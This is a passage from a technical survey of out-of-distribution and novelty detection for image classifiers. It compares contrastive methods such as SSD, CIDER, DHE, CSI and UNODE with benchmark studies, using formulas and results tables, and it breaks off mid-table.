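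Training repeats such steps for familiar images only, so their vectors tend to grow. This isn't guaranteed, because a real network changes shared weights rather than individual vectors, and the same update may also lengthen the vectors of unfamiliar images. A detector that normalises its features discards this difference in length, but keeping the length isn't always better. Müller and Hein found that images with short feature vectors could pass as familiar under a Mahalanobis score, whereas the norm score would treat them as unfamiliar.

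### SSD and directions of high variance

Sehwag and colleagues built SSD for unlabeled data. They trained an encoder with SimCLR's loss, scaled its features to unit length, and grouped the training images with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of m cluster centres. The score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the new image to any cluster, computed using each cluster's own mean and covariance.

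Testing one principal component at a time, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution data, supported the choice of Mahalanobis distance. The components with the most variance separated the two datasets least, and they would dominate the distance without the Mahalanobis rescaling.

*SSD* reported results that matched, and sometimes beat, those of detectors trained on labels. If labels are available, an extension called SSD+ uses the supervised contrastive loss instead. It still groups the features by k-means, since this worked better than grouping them by label. A second extension uses one to five images from each class of the OOD data. It fits a Gaussian to augmented copies of these images and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the ID data. An ordinary covariance estimate is unreliable with so few images, so this extension uses a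 shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

The choice of score can matter a great deal when the encoder was trained without labels. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* examined features from MoCo, a contrastive method that stores features of earlier images to use as negatives. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, a density score had an AUROC of 57.4%, while Mahalanobis distance reached 90.8% on the same features. The paper linked such differences to a few directions of high variance, which can help or harm detection depending on how the score weights them.

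These directions are not always useless. Ren and colleagues found that, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the high-variance components were the ones that distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the training data. The two findings come from models trained with different losses and opposite choices of ID data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### From neighbours to class prototypes

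Two later methods start from labeled data. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes both and compares them with its own method, DHE.

Deep nearest neighbours, or KNN+ (Sun and colleagues, 2022), uses the same supervised contrastive training loss as SSD+ but scores each input by its distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.

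CIDER (Ming et al., 2023) changes the loss. It gives each class a prototype, a unit vector μ, and models the class as a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian. The density at an image's feature vector z is proportional to exp(κ zᵀμ), where κ sets how tightly the class gathers around its prototype. One part of the loss pulls images towards their class prototype, and the other pushes the prototypes apart. CIDER updates the prototypes throughout training as moving averages of the features.

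Zou and colleagues objected that this process can stop at an arrangement that isn't the most spread out. DHE therefore fixes the prototypes before it trains the network. It starts from the average vector of each class and minimises an angular spread loss:

L_as = (1/K) Σᵢ log [ (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp((μᵢᵀμⱼ + 1/(K − 1))² / t) ]

K is the number of classes and t a temperature. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every pair of prototypes has the similarity −1/(K − 1). For three classes, that means angles of 120 degrees. For 100 classes, it means 90.6 degrees, barely more than a right angle. DHE then trains the encoder to minimise the average of

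−log [ exp(zᵀμ_y/t) / Σⱼ exp(zᵀμⱼ/t) ]

where y is the image's class. This works like the contrastive loss, except that each image is compared with K fixed prototypes instead of the other images in the batch.

The paper offers two theorems in support. In the first, the false positive rate of a distance-based score is proportional to the average distance from an image to its class prototype, divided by the average distance between prototypes. This can't hold in general without a condition on the OOD data, and the theorem includes none. If an encoder placed every OOD image exactly on a prototype, the detector would accept them all, however far apart the prototypes were. The theorem is better taken as a reason to want compact, well-separated classes than as a formula for the error rate.

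The second theorem concerns the best arrangement of the prototypes. Expanding the squared distances gives

½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² = K² − ‖Σᵢ μᵢ‖²

so the total can't exceed K². Zou and colleagues state that it reaches K² if and only if all pairs have the similarity −1/(K − 1). The "if" part is correct, but the "only if" part fails from four classes upwards, since any prototypes that add up to zero reach the bound. Two prototypes at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0) give a total of 16, which is 4², although two pairs of classes coincide. This doesn't damage the method, because the angular spread loss targets the equal angles directly and not the total distance. But equal angles need at least K − 1 dimensions. DHE's 128 are enough for 100 classes and would be too few for ImageNet's thousand.

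Zou and colleagues compared the methods on a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The figures are averages over five OOD datasets:

| Training loss | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 62.3% | 86.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | k-th neighbour (KNN+) | 62.2% | 86.4% |
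| CIDER | Mahalanobis | 49.4% | 88.0% |
| CIDER | k-th neighbour | 48.9% | 87.4% |
| DHE | Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 89.0% |
| DHE | k-th neighbour | 43.5% | 87.8% |

For each of the three losses that use labels contrastively, switching between the two distances changed FPR95 by about one point or less, while changing the loss moved it by up to 19 points. With the MoCo features, by contrast, the choice of score changed AUROC by 33 points. The choice of distance probably matters less for the losses that use labels because labels gather each class into a compact group, which a Gaussian and a neighbour search describe about equally well.

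DHE's lead over CIDER is clearer in FPR95 than in AUROC, where the gap is 0.4 points with the k-th neighbour and one point with Mahalanobis distance. DHE also trained faster, taking 50 seconds per epoch compared with CIDER's 131, because it does not keep updating its prototypes. The five OOD datasets contain house numbers, textures and scenes, so the table can't show whether spreading the prototypes helps detect new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

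## Contrasting an image with shifted copies of itself

SimCLR's features tend to get worse when it treats a rotated photograph as the same instance as the upright one. Tack and colleagues found that rotation helps novelty detection if the network instead learns to tell an image apart from rotated copies of itself. Their method, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), trains a network this way without class labels or OOD images.

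The rotated copies serve as substitutes for novel images. An upside-down dog has the same colours and fur as the dogs in the training data, few of which are upside down. A network that learns to separate upright images from rotated ones may also separate familiar images from genuinely novel ones.

### Rotated copies as negatives

CSI uses two sets of image changes. The aligned augmentations T are random cropping, horizontal flips, colour distortion and conversion to grey. The shifting transformations S are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The developer makes all four rotated versions of each image, treats them as four different images, and applies the SimCLR loss to the enlarged batch:

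L_con-SI = L_SimCLR(B₀ ∪ B₉₀ ∪ B₁₈₀ ∪ B₂₇₀; T)

Here B₉₀ is the batch after a 90-degree rotation, and so on. A batch of 32 images in four rotations gives 128 rotated images, and taking two views of each gives 256 views. Each view has one positive, the other view of the same image in the same rotation. The remaining 254 views are negatives, of which six show the same image in the other three rotations and 248 come from the other 31 images.

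Six negatives out of 254 can still matter because the loss pushes hardest on the negatives most similar to the query. In the earlier example with τ = 0.5, the query was a crop of a dog, and its negatives were another dog and a truck. Suppose a rotated copy of the first dog, with a similarity of 0.7, joins the negatives. Its exponential is e^1.4 = 4.06, which raises the loss from 0.48 to 0.83. Training then pushes the rotated copy away four times as hard as the truck and 1.5 times as hard as the other dog.

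### Naming the rotation

The contrastive loss separates individual images, so it doesn't require upright images of different dogs to have anything in common. CSI therefore adds a linear layer that predicts the rotation from the encoder's features. For B images and K transformations, its loss is the average cross-entropy over all 2BK views:

L_cls-SI = −(1/(2BK)) Σ log p(S | x̃)

Here x̃ is a view and S is the transformation that produced it. This is the rotation-prediction task of the earlier methods, applied to cropped and recoloured views. The full loss is

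L_CSI = L_con-SI + λ L_cls-SI

and Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

### The combined score

The basic detection score multiplies the similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the feature vector:

s_con(x) = maxₘ sim(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ‖z(x)‖

CSI computes this score for each rotation of the new image, comparing the rotated image with training images in the same rotation. It also takes the rotation classifier's logit for the correct answer, w_Sᵀf(S(x)), where w_S is the layer's weight vector for transformation S. The final score adds the two kinds of evidence:

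s_CSI(x) = Σ_S [ s_con(S(x))/a_S + w_Sᵀf(S(x))/b_S ]

The constants a_S and b_S are the averages of the two quantities over the training images, so a typical training image scores about 1 on each term and about 8 in total. Suppose a new image has, in every rotation, a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour, a vector 70% as long as the training average, and a logit half the average. Each rotation then contributes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.06, and the four rotations add up to 4.24.

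CSI uses the logit, so it avoids the 0/0 ratio that Bergman and Hoshen identified in softmax probabilities. But training still doesn't determine how large the logit will be for a novel image.

The ablation by Tack and colleagues supports the use of vector length, which a reviewer of their paper thought poorly motivated. On one-class CIFAR-10, the contrastive part of the score reached 90.1% with similarity alone, 92.7% with length alone and 93.3% with both. On one-class ImageNet-30, a set of photographs in 30 classes, length had a larger advantage over similarity (88.6% versus 83.2%).

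### How much each part contributes

Tack and colleagues trained the same 18-layer ResNet with each loss on one-class CIFAR-10:

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Contrasting rotated copies only | 91.6% |
| Classifying rotations only | 88.6% |
| Both | 94.3% |

The score changed along with the loss, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. A second test used the fully trained network throughout. The basic score, computed from a single view, reached 91.3%, so better features account for a good part of the improvement. The rotation logits alone reached 93.8%, compared with 88.6% for the network trained only to classify rotations. Contrastive training had therefore made the rotation classifier itself a much better detector.

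The researchers trained SimCLR and CSI on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each model's features. Accuracy was 90.48% for SimCLR and 90.19% for CSI, so the gain doesn't come from features that separate classes better.

### Results reported in 2020

CSI outperformed the transformation-prediction methods in every setting that Tack and colleagues tested. The middle column gives the best AUROC among those methods.

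| Training data | Novel data | Transformation prediction | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | Other nine classes | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| One of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups | Other groups | 79.8% | 89.6% |
| One ImageNet-30 class | Other 29 classes | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| All of CIFAR-10, unlabeled | CIFAR-100 | 82.3% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came on novel data that the older methods could barely detect. With unlabeled ImageNet-30 as the training data and photographs of places as the novel data, CSI scored 78.3%. Rotation and shift prediction scored 53.1%, probably because streets and kitchens are as easy to orient as the familiar objects.

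Detection was weak for some pairs of classes, which the averages don't show. A network trained on cats detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0%, although one trained on dogs detected cats with 90.3%. Deer and horses showed a similar imbalance, with 69.0% when the network was trained on deer and 94.2% when it was trained on horses.

The figure for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is still competitive with some much newer detectors. *DUO* (2026) reports 0.876 on this pair for its own diffusion-based method and 0.880 for another, EigenScore, while most other diffusion baselines are close to chance. The networks and training differ, so a gap of one or two points doesn't show which method is best.

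CSI's version for labeled data gives each view a joint label, such as "dog, rotated by 90 degrees", and treats two views as positives only if both the class and the rotation match. The joint labels already separate the rotations, so this version drops the extra classification loss. After training, the developer fits a linear classifier to the features and uses its top softmax probability as the score.

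With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, a classifier trained with cross-entropy scored 85.8% on detection, one trained with the supervised contrastive loss scored 88.6%, and CSI scored 90.5%. Averaging CSI's logits over the four rotations of each test image raised its score to 92.2%. Accuracy on the known classes also rose, from 93.0% with cross-entropy to 94.8% with CSI and 96.1% with averaging. Vaze and colleagues later linked higher accuracy to better detection of unknown classes, so part of the detection gain may come from a better classifier.

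### Choosing a transformation by its OOD-ness

Tack and colleagues compared six transformations, including rotation. To choose among them without novel images, they proposed a measure called OOD-ness. To compute it for a transformation, the developer trains plain SimCLR on the familiar images and measures the AUROC of its basic score at separating these images from transformed copies. A value near 50% means that the score barely separates the two.

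The table shows the OOD-ness of each transformation on one-class CIFAR-10 and the detection AUROC when the network learned to treat transformed copies as the same instance (aligned) or as different instances (shifted). Plain SimCLR had an AUROC of 87.9%.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | Aligned | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the edges | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Add Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
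| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Blank out a patch | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Cut into equal parts and shuffle | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Rotate | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |

Every transformation improved detection when used for shifting, and all but blurring worsened it when used for alignment. Rotation's detection score differed by almost 18 points between the two uses. The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness were also the best two for shifting, but OOD-ness was a less reliable guide to the rest. For example, blanking out a patch had the third-highest OOD-ness but the second-lowest detection score when used for shifting.

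High OOD-ness can't be enough on its own. Replacing each photograph with random noise would presumably give an OOD-ness near 100%, but a network could learn to reject noise without learning anything about dogs. Tack and colleagues therefore also required the transformed images to remain "semantically meaningful". They had no measure for this, so the developer has to judge it.

A poorly chosen transformation can make detection worse. Tack and colleagues tested this using the Describable Textures Dataset as familiar data and photographs of fabrics as novel data. Rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, close to chance, while Gaussian noise had 75.7%. Plain SimCLR detected the fabrics with an AUROC of 70.3%. Adding rotation as a shift lowered this to 65.9%, while adding noise instead raised it to 80.1%.

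Textures have no right way up, so when the shifted copies are rotations, the network can reduce CSI's two losses only by relying on incidental details, such as the direction of the light, or by memorising images. Adding noise visibly changes a texture, so with noisy copies the network can learn what clean textures have in common.

### The cost of extra views

Using four rotations quadruples the number of views. To limit memory use, Tack and colleagues capped each batch at 512 images, including the rotated copies. Each batch therefore contained 128 different originals, compared with 512 for plain SimCLR, so one pass through the training data takes four times as many steps.

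Testing is also slower. Averaging the score over 40 altered versions of each test image gave 94.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for four versions. About two points of the headline result therefore depend on the extra runs of the network.

The nearest-neighbour search requires stored features for the training images in every rotation. For one CIFAR-10 class, that means 20,000 vectors of 128 numbers. Tack and colleagues reduced this storage by grouping the features with k-means and keeping only the cluster centres. With 1% as many centres as training images, the AUROC fell by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

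### Contrast or a good guess?

CSI's results could come from contrastive training or from a lucky match between rotation and the kind of novelty in the tests. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain mostly upright objects. One reviewer of the paper by Tack and colleagues doubted that rotation would be enough outside such curated datasets. Another asked for a more principled way to choose the transformations. The researchers' poster lists the choice of which transformations to contrast as an open question.

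Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) made the criticism more general in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, arguing that researchers who cherry-pick augmentations for anomaly detection create an "illusion of success". A researcher can use a labeled benchmark to check which augmentation suits its anomalies, but a developer who has only familiar images can't check which will suit the novelties to come. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) also states that augmentation settings determine whether detection succeeds. Its method tunes them on an unlabeled mixture of normal and anomalous images, which is easier to obtain than labeled anomalies but still requires some anomalies.

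Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, tried to automate the choice of transformations. Their method, UNODE, starts with a list of transformations that had harmed SimCLR when used as aligned augmentations. It uses a pretrained network to extract features from the original and transformed images, then estimates how far each transformation shifts the feature distribution. UNODE then applies random combinations of the transformations, favouring those that cause the largest shifts.

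UNODE uses the transformed images in two losses. The first, a contrastive loss, pulls two views of a familiar image together and pushes them away from transformed images. Unlike CSI's, it doesn't push different familiar images apart. The second loss trains a classifier to distinguish original images from transformed ones.

Because the negatives are a separate component, Mirzaei and colleagues could replace them without changing the rest of the method. The table gives one-class AUROCs on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the industrial images of MVTec AD. CutPaste copies a patch of an image to another place in the same image, and Mixup blends two images.

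| Negatives | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary contrastive training) | 95.7% | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| Rotation | 98.5% | 87.9% | 64.3% |
| CutPaste | 98.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% |
| Mixup | 94.1% | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| UNODE's automatic choice | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% |

On MVTec AD, changing the negatives from rotation to CutPaste raised the score by 31 points, because a misplaced patch resembles a defect. The same change lowered the score on CIFAR-10 by four points. UNODE, which chooses negatives automatically, did best on all three datasets, but its lead over CutPaste is smaller than the paper suggests. Mirzaei and colleagues give CutPaste's average as 83.6%, but its three scores average 92.5%, compared with 97.3% for UNODE.

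Their theoretical argument helps explain why negatives that suit one dataset fail on another. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, centred at the origin. Novel inputs have the same spread around a, and the artificial negatives around a′. The best classifier for separating familiar inputs from the negatives flags an input x when

a′ᵀx/‖a′‖ > ‖a′‖/2

Suppose the novel inputs lie around (4, 0). If the negatives also lie there, the threshold is 2 and the classifier misses 2.3% of the novel inputs. If the negatives lie around (8, 0), the threshold moves to 4 and the classifier misses half of the novel inputs. Mirzaei and colleagues concluded that negatives should stay close to the familiar data.

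The direction of the negatives matters even more. If they lie around (0, 4), the classifier ignores the first coordinate and flags only 2.3% of novel inputs, no more than the share of familiar inputs it flags. Distance affects only the threshold in this model, so the AUROC is 99.8% whether the negatives lie around (4, 0) or (8, 0), but it is 50% when they lie around (0, 4). A deep network isn't a linear classifier, so distance may also influence which features it learns. Still, the negatives need to differ from familiar images in the same way that real novelties do, and familiar images alone aren't enough to determine how that is. UNODE selects transformations automatically, but the problem remains because people chose the list it selects from.

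Contrastive training also contributes less in UNODE's ablations than in CSI's. On CIFAR-10, UNODE's contrastive loss alone scored 76.4%, the original-or-transformed classifier alone 94.1%, and the two together 96.6%. In CSI, contrast alone had beaten classification alone by three points. How much each loss contributes therefore depends on the design. In both methods the combination did best, but unsuitable negatives could erase the benefit, so contrastive training doesn't seem to make up for a poor choice of negatives.

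### Generating the negatives

A developer can also train a generative model to make new images that are slightly wrong, instead of transforming familiar ones. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzaei, Salehi and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They stopped its training early so that its images would differ subtly from the familiar class. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained network to separate real images from generated ones. The detection score is the sum of squared distances from a new image's features to those of its nearest training images. This method doesn't use a contrastive loss, so it tests whether good negatives help without one.

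The researchers wanted to detect novelties very similar to the familiar class, so one of their tests paired each CIFAR-10 class with the most similar class in CIFAR-100. The pretrained network scored 65.5% on these pairs before fine-tuning and 90.0% after.

The result depends on when the diffusion model stops training. Mirzae and colleagues tracked its progress with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike.

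| FID when training stopped | CIFAR-10, one class against the rest | Most similar CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7% | 87.1% |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1% | 90.0% |
| Below 20 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

Improving the generator eventually makes the detector worse, because if the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, the network would be learning to reject familiar images. Mirzae and colleagues considered the method robust to when generator training stops, within a reasonable range, but that range differs between datasets. They stopped at an FID of about 40 for small images and about 200 for large ones.

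The type of generator matters too. On photographs of weather conditions, the pretrained network scored 86.5% without generated images. Adding diffusion images raised the score to 97.0%, but adding images from any one of six other generators lowered it, in one case to 69.6%. Several of the six were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers suspected that visible flaws and a lack of variety made these images harmful, since a network can learn to spot the flaws instead of what makes an image novel.

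On datasets with very similar classes, the method scored much higher than CSI: 90.8% against 66.5% on car models, and 91.2% against 50.4% on white blood cells. Most of this gap probably comes from pretraining, because CSI started from random weights. PANDA, a pretrained detector that doesn't use generated images, scored 87.6% and 87.4% on the same datasets.

It is unclear how well the method detects defects. Mirzae and colleagues reported 86.4% on MVTec AD, but in a later comparison Mirzaei and colleagues listed the same method at 50.8%, which is about chance level. The two teams shared members, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap.

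Other researchers generate outliers to improve detectors that use class labels. *What Information Matters?* (2026) traces this work from GANs to VOS, which samples artificial features from the low-probability regions of Gaussians, and then to diffusion models. Dream-OOD, one of the diffusion methods, slightly alters the text embeddings that guide an image generator so that the images fall near the boundary of a class (*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, 2026). A successor, NCIS, replaces these simple alterations with ones that follow the shape of the familiar data more closely.

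By 2026, the approach had spread beyond image classification. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to create unfamiliar objects, then trains an object detector to locate them and assign them to one extra class. *Learning to Explore* (2026) generates outliers for graphs (data made of nodes and links). It trains a policy to search for useful outliers and penalises those that fall too close to the training data or inside it.

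## Results on classes never seen in training

Most of the comparisons in which CSI, GOAD and C2AE did best come from the papers that introduced those methods. Researchers who test several methods on the same networks and datasets usually find smaller differences, and the ranking often changes from one dataset to the next.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN and left out pairs whose classes overlapped. They used no OOD images for tuning and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the last features only. They repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training data. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which one method had a higher AUROC than another.

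| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

Tajwar and colleagues attributed the reversal to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 5,000 images.

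They tested a distance that needs no covariance matrix, which they named POD. It averages the squared distance from the new image's features h to M stored images of a class, then takes the smallest average over the classes. If z̄ is the mean of the stored features zⱼ, that average equals

(1/M) Σⱼ ‖h − zⱼ‖² = ‖h − z̄‖² + (1/M) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

POD is therefore the squared distance to the class mean plus a penalty for classes that are spread out. POD beat Mahalanobis on only 4 pairs with all the data but on 10 with a tenth of the data, which fits the explanation. ODIN still beat POD on 13 pairs with the smaller dataset. Less data also makes the classifier worse, which may harm some scores more than others.

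Tuning the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis on OOD images did not remove the reversal. With this tuning, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs when using all the data and on 6 when using a tenth of it.

Win counts don't measure the size of each win, and these 16 pairs are not independent because they share three training datasets. Even if they were independent, one or the other of two equally good methods would win 12 or more about 8% of the time. The change from 12 wins to 3 is stronger evidence than either count alone.

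Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. MSP used a linear classifier, and the distance method measured each point's distance to its nearest training point. Both classified the familiar test points perfectly.

In one dataset, the novel points lay far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so it was more confident about every novel point than about any familiar one. MSP had an AUROC of 0%, and distance from the training data had an AUROC of 100%.

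In the other, the familiar points were widely spread and the novel ones lay near the boundary, next to a few stray training points. MSP scored 100% because the classifier was unsure about every novel point. The distance method scored 32.5%, worse than chance, because many novel points were closer to a stray training point than familiar test points were to their own neighbours.

Two classes centred at −2 and 2 on a line illustrate both effects. Suppose the classifier's confidence at x is 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)). It is 0.9997 at a class centre, even higher at a novel point at 10, and only 0.69 at a novel point at 0.2. MSP would miss the point at 10 and catch the one at 0.2. If one stray training point lies at 0.3, the distance method would do the reverse.

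### Four training losses on one network

Much newer evidence on the training loss comes from Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained the same 18-layer ResNet with four losses that use class labels, five times each, and followed the OpenOOD test procedure:

- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss.
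- **Prototype loss** gives each class a point in feature space and turns the squared distances to these points into class probabilities. A further term pulls each image towards its own class's point.
- **Triplet loss** takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class. The loss is zero once the squared distance to the different class exceeds the distance to the same class by a margin of 1.
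- **Average precision (AP) loss** ranks images by their score for a class and penalises images of other classes that rank too high. If the two images of a class rank first and third, their precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the loss is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

Each loss was paired with a score suited to its output. For the triplet loss, this was the distance to the nearest training image. The other three losses used MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

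The table gives accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on near and far OOD data, both in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID data | Loss | Accuracy | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| | Prototype | 95.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 |
| | Triplet | 93.6 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| | AP | 94.9 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
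| | Prototype | 78.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| | Triplet | 69.0 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| | AP | 77.2 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7 | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| | Prototype | 86.1 | 80.8 | 89.7 |
| | Triplet | 68.1 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| | AP | 86.7 | 82.5 | 90.5 |

No alternative except triplet loss differed from cross-entropy by more than 2.8 AUROC points. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy scored slightly below AP and triplet loss on both kinds of OOD data. With more classes, cross-entropy had the best near-OOD score, and Genç and colleagues recommend it as the default for this setting.

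The triplet loss results on CIFAR-100 show why near and far OOD results should be reported separately. Triplet loss was eight points less accurate than cross-entropy and four points worse on near OOD data, but matched it on far OOD data. Apparently a network needs to separate the known classes well to detect a new class that resembles one of them, but not to detect a house number. Vaze and colleagues had also found that accuracy predicts detection of near classes better than detection of far ones. But prototype loss, the most accurate on CIFAR-100, still did worse than cross-entropy on both kinds of OOD data.

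The comparison may understate how well prototype loss performs, because its class probabilities can be high even for an image far from every prototype. Bergman and Hoshen had already corrected the same flaw in GOAD. Scoring by the distance to the nearest prototype would also avoid it, but Genç and colleagues do not report testing this. They state that their results compare pairs of loss and score and do not isolate the effect of the loss.

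They also left out contrastive training because it needs special augmentations and large batches. Their results therefore don't contradict the large gains on far-OOD data that Zou and colleagues found when using contrastive losses with labels.

### Which score suits which features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared more than 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) that had learned from a large image collection and that they then fine-tuned. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups, or TinyImageNet.

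Their main metric was the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each threshold, this curve gives the probability that the classifier gets an input wrong and the detector accepts it. The area averages this probability over all thresholds, so lower is better. For the OOD tests, they dropped familiar images that the classifier had mislabeled, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a detector's result.

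They ranked the scores within each test and looked for groups at the top whose members a statistical test could not tell apart. These groups were:

| Task | VGG-13 from scratch | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting errors on known classes | Probability scores such as MSP | Probability scores such as MSP |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Farther OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

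Energy is log Σ exp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the logits, and it usually depends mostly on the largest one. NNGuide uses an image's nearest neighbours among the training features, fDBD uses its distance from the boundaries between classes, and CTM uses its cosine similarity to the typical features of a class. GradNorm measures how much the network's weights would change if training pushed its output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Kernel PCA error measures how badly a compressed description of the training features reconstructs a new image's features.

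Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the pattern to neural collapse, which happens late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the last layer's weights line up with the means. In VGG-13 trained on TinyImageNet, the features were close to this state. An ID image then has a cosine similarity near 1 to its class mean, which is the quantity CTM measures, while an OOD image that falls between the means has a lower one. The fine-tuned ViT showed much weaker collapse, so class means described its features less well.

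The explanation assumes that OOD images fall between the class means, but near-OOD images may not. The two networks also differ in both architecture and training. The experiment can't show which of these matters because it includes neither a ViT trained from scratch nor a pretrained convolutional network.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The paper's detailed AUGRC figures suggest that at least one popular addition, Monte Carlo dropout, has a small effect. It runs the network repeatedly, 50 times here, with random units switched off, and combines the outputs. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, it lowered the best AUGRC on each OOD dataset by 1% to 3%. On CIFAR-10, it made results slightly worse for seven of eight OOD datasets. These figures compare the best configuration for each dataset, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might see even less benefit.

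### Open-set and OOD tests of the same methods

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tests whether the same methods succeed at both tasks. It pairs each of three training methods with a range of scoring rules, using an 18-layer ResNet and averaging over five runs.

Besides cross-entropy, they trained with ARPL+CS, which learns points far from every known class, and with Outlier Exposure, which trains on a collection of outlier images. The OOD column below averages six datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and the open-set column averages four of the tasks on which Oza and Patel tested C2AE.

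| Training | Score | OOD AUROC | Open-set AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Cross-entropy | Largest logit | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Cross-entropy | G-ODIN | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| ARPL+CS | MSP | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| ARPL+CS | Largest logit | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | MSP | 98.6% | 93.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Largest logit | 98.6% | 93.6% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that methods that do well on other datasets also tend to do well on unknown classes from similar data. G-ODIN, a version of ODIN with learned settings, is an exception. Among the methods trained with cross-entropy, it scored highest on other datasets and lowest on unknown classes. With cross-entropy, replacing MSP with the largest logit gained about one point, and Outlier Exposure gained three to five.

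A change in training can also affect one kind of test but not the other. Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two images and their labels. With the largest logit as the score, it lowered the OOD average from 94.4% to 86.6%, while the open-set average stayed at about 90% and accuracy rose slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that blending reduces the size of the logits, on which this score depends, but this can't fully explain the difference because the open-set tests used the same score.

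They then tested a 50-layer ResNet on larger images, using Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table gives AUROC with the largest logit as the score. The number before each slash is for the easy unknown classes, and the number after it is for the hard ones, which are more similar to the known classes. The outliers came from two photograph collections, Places and YFCC15M.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
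|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
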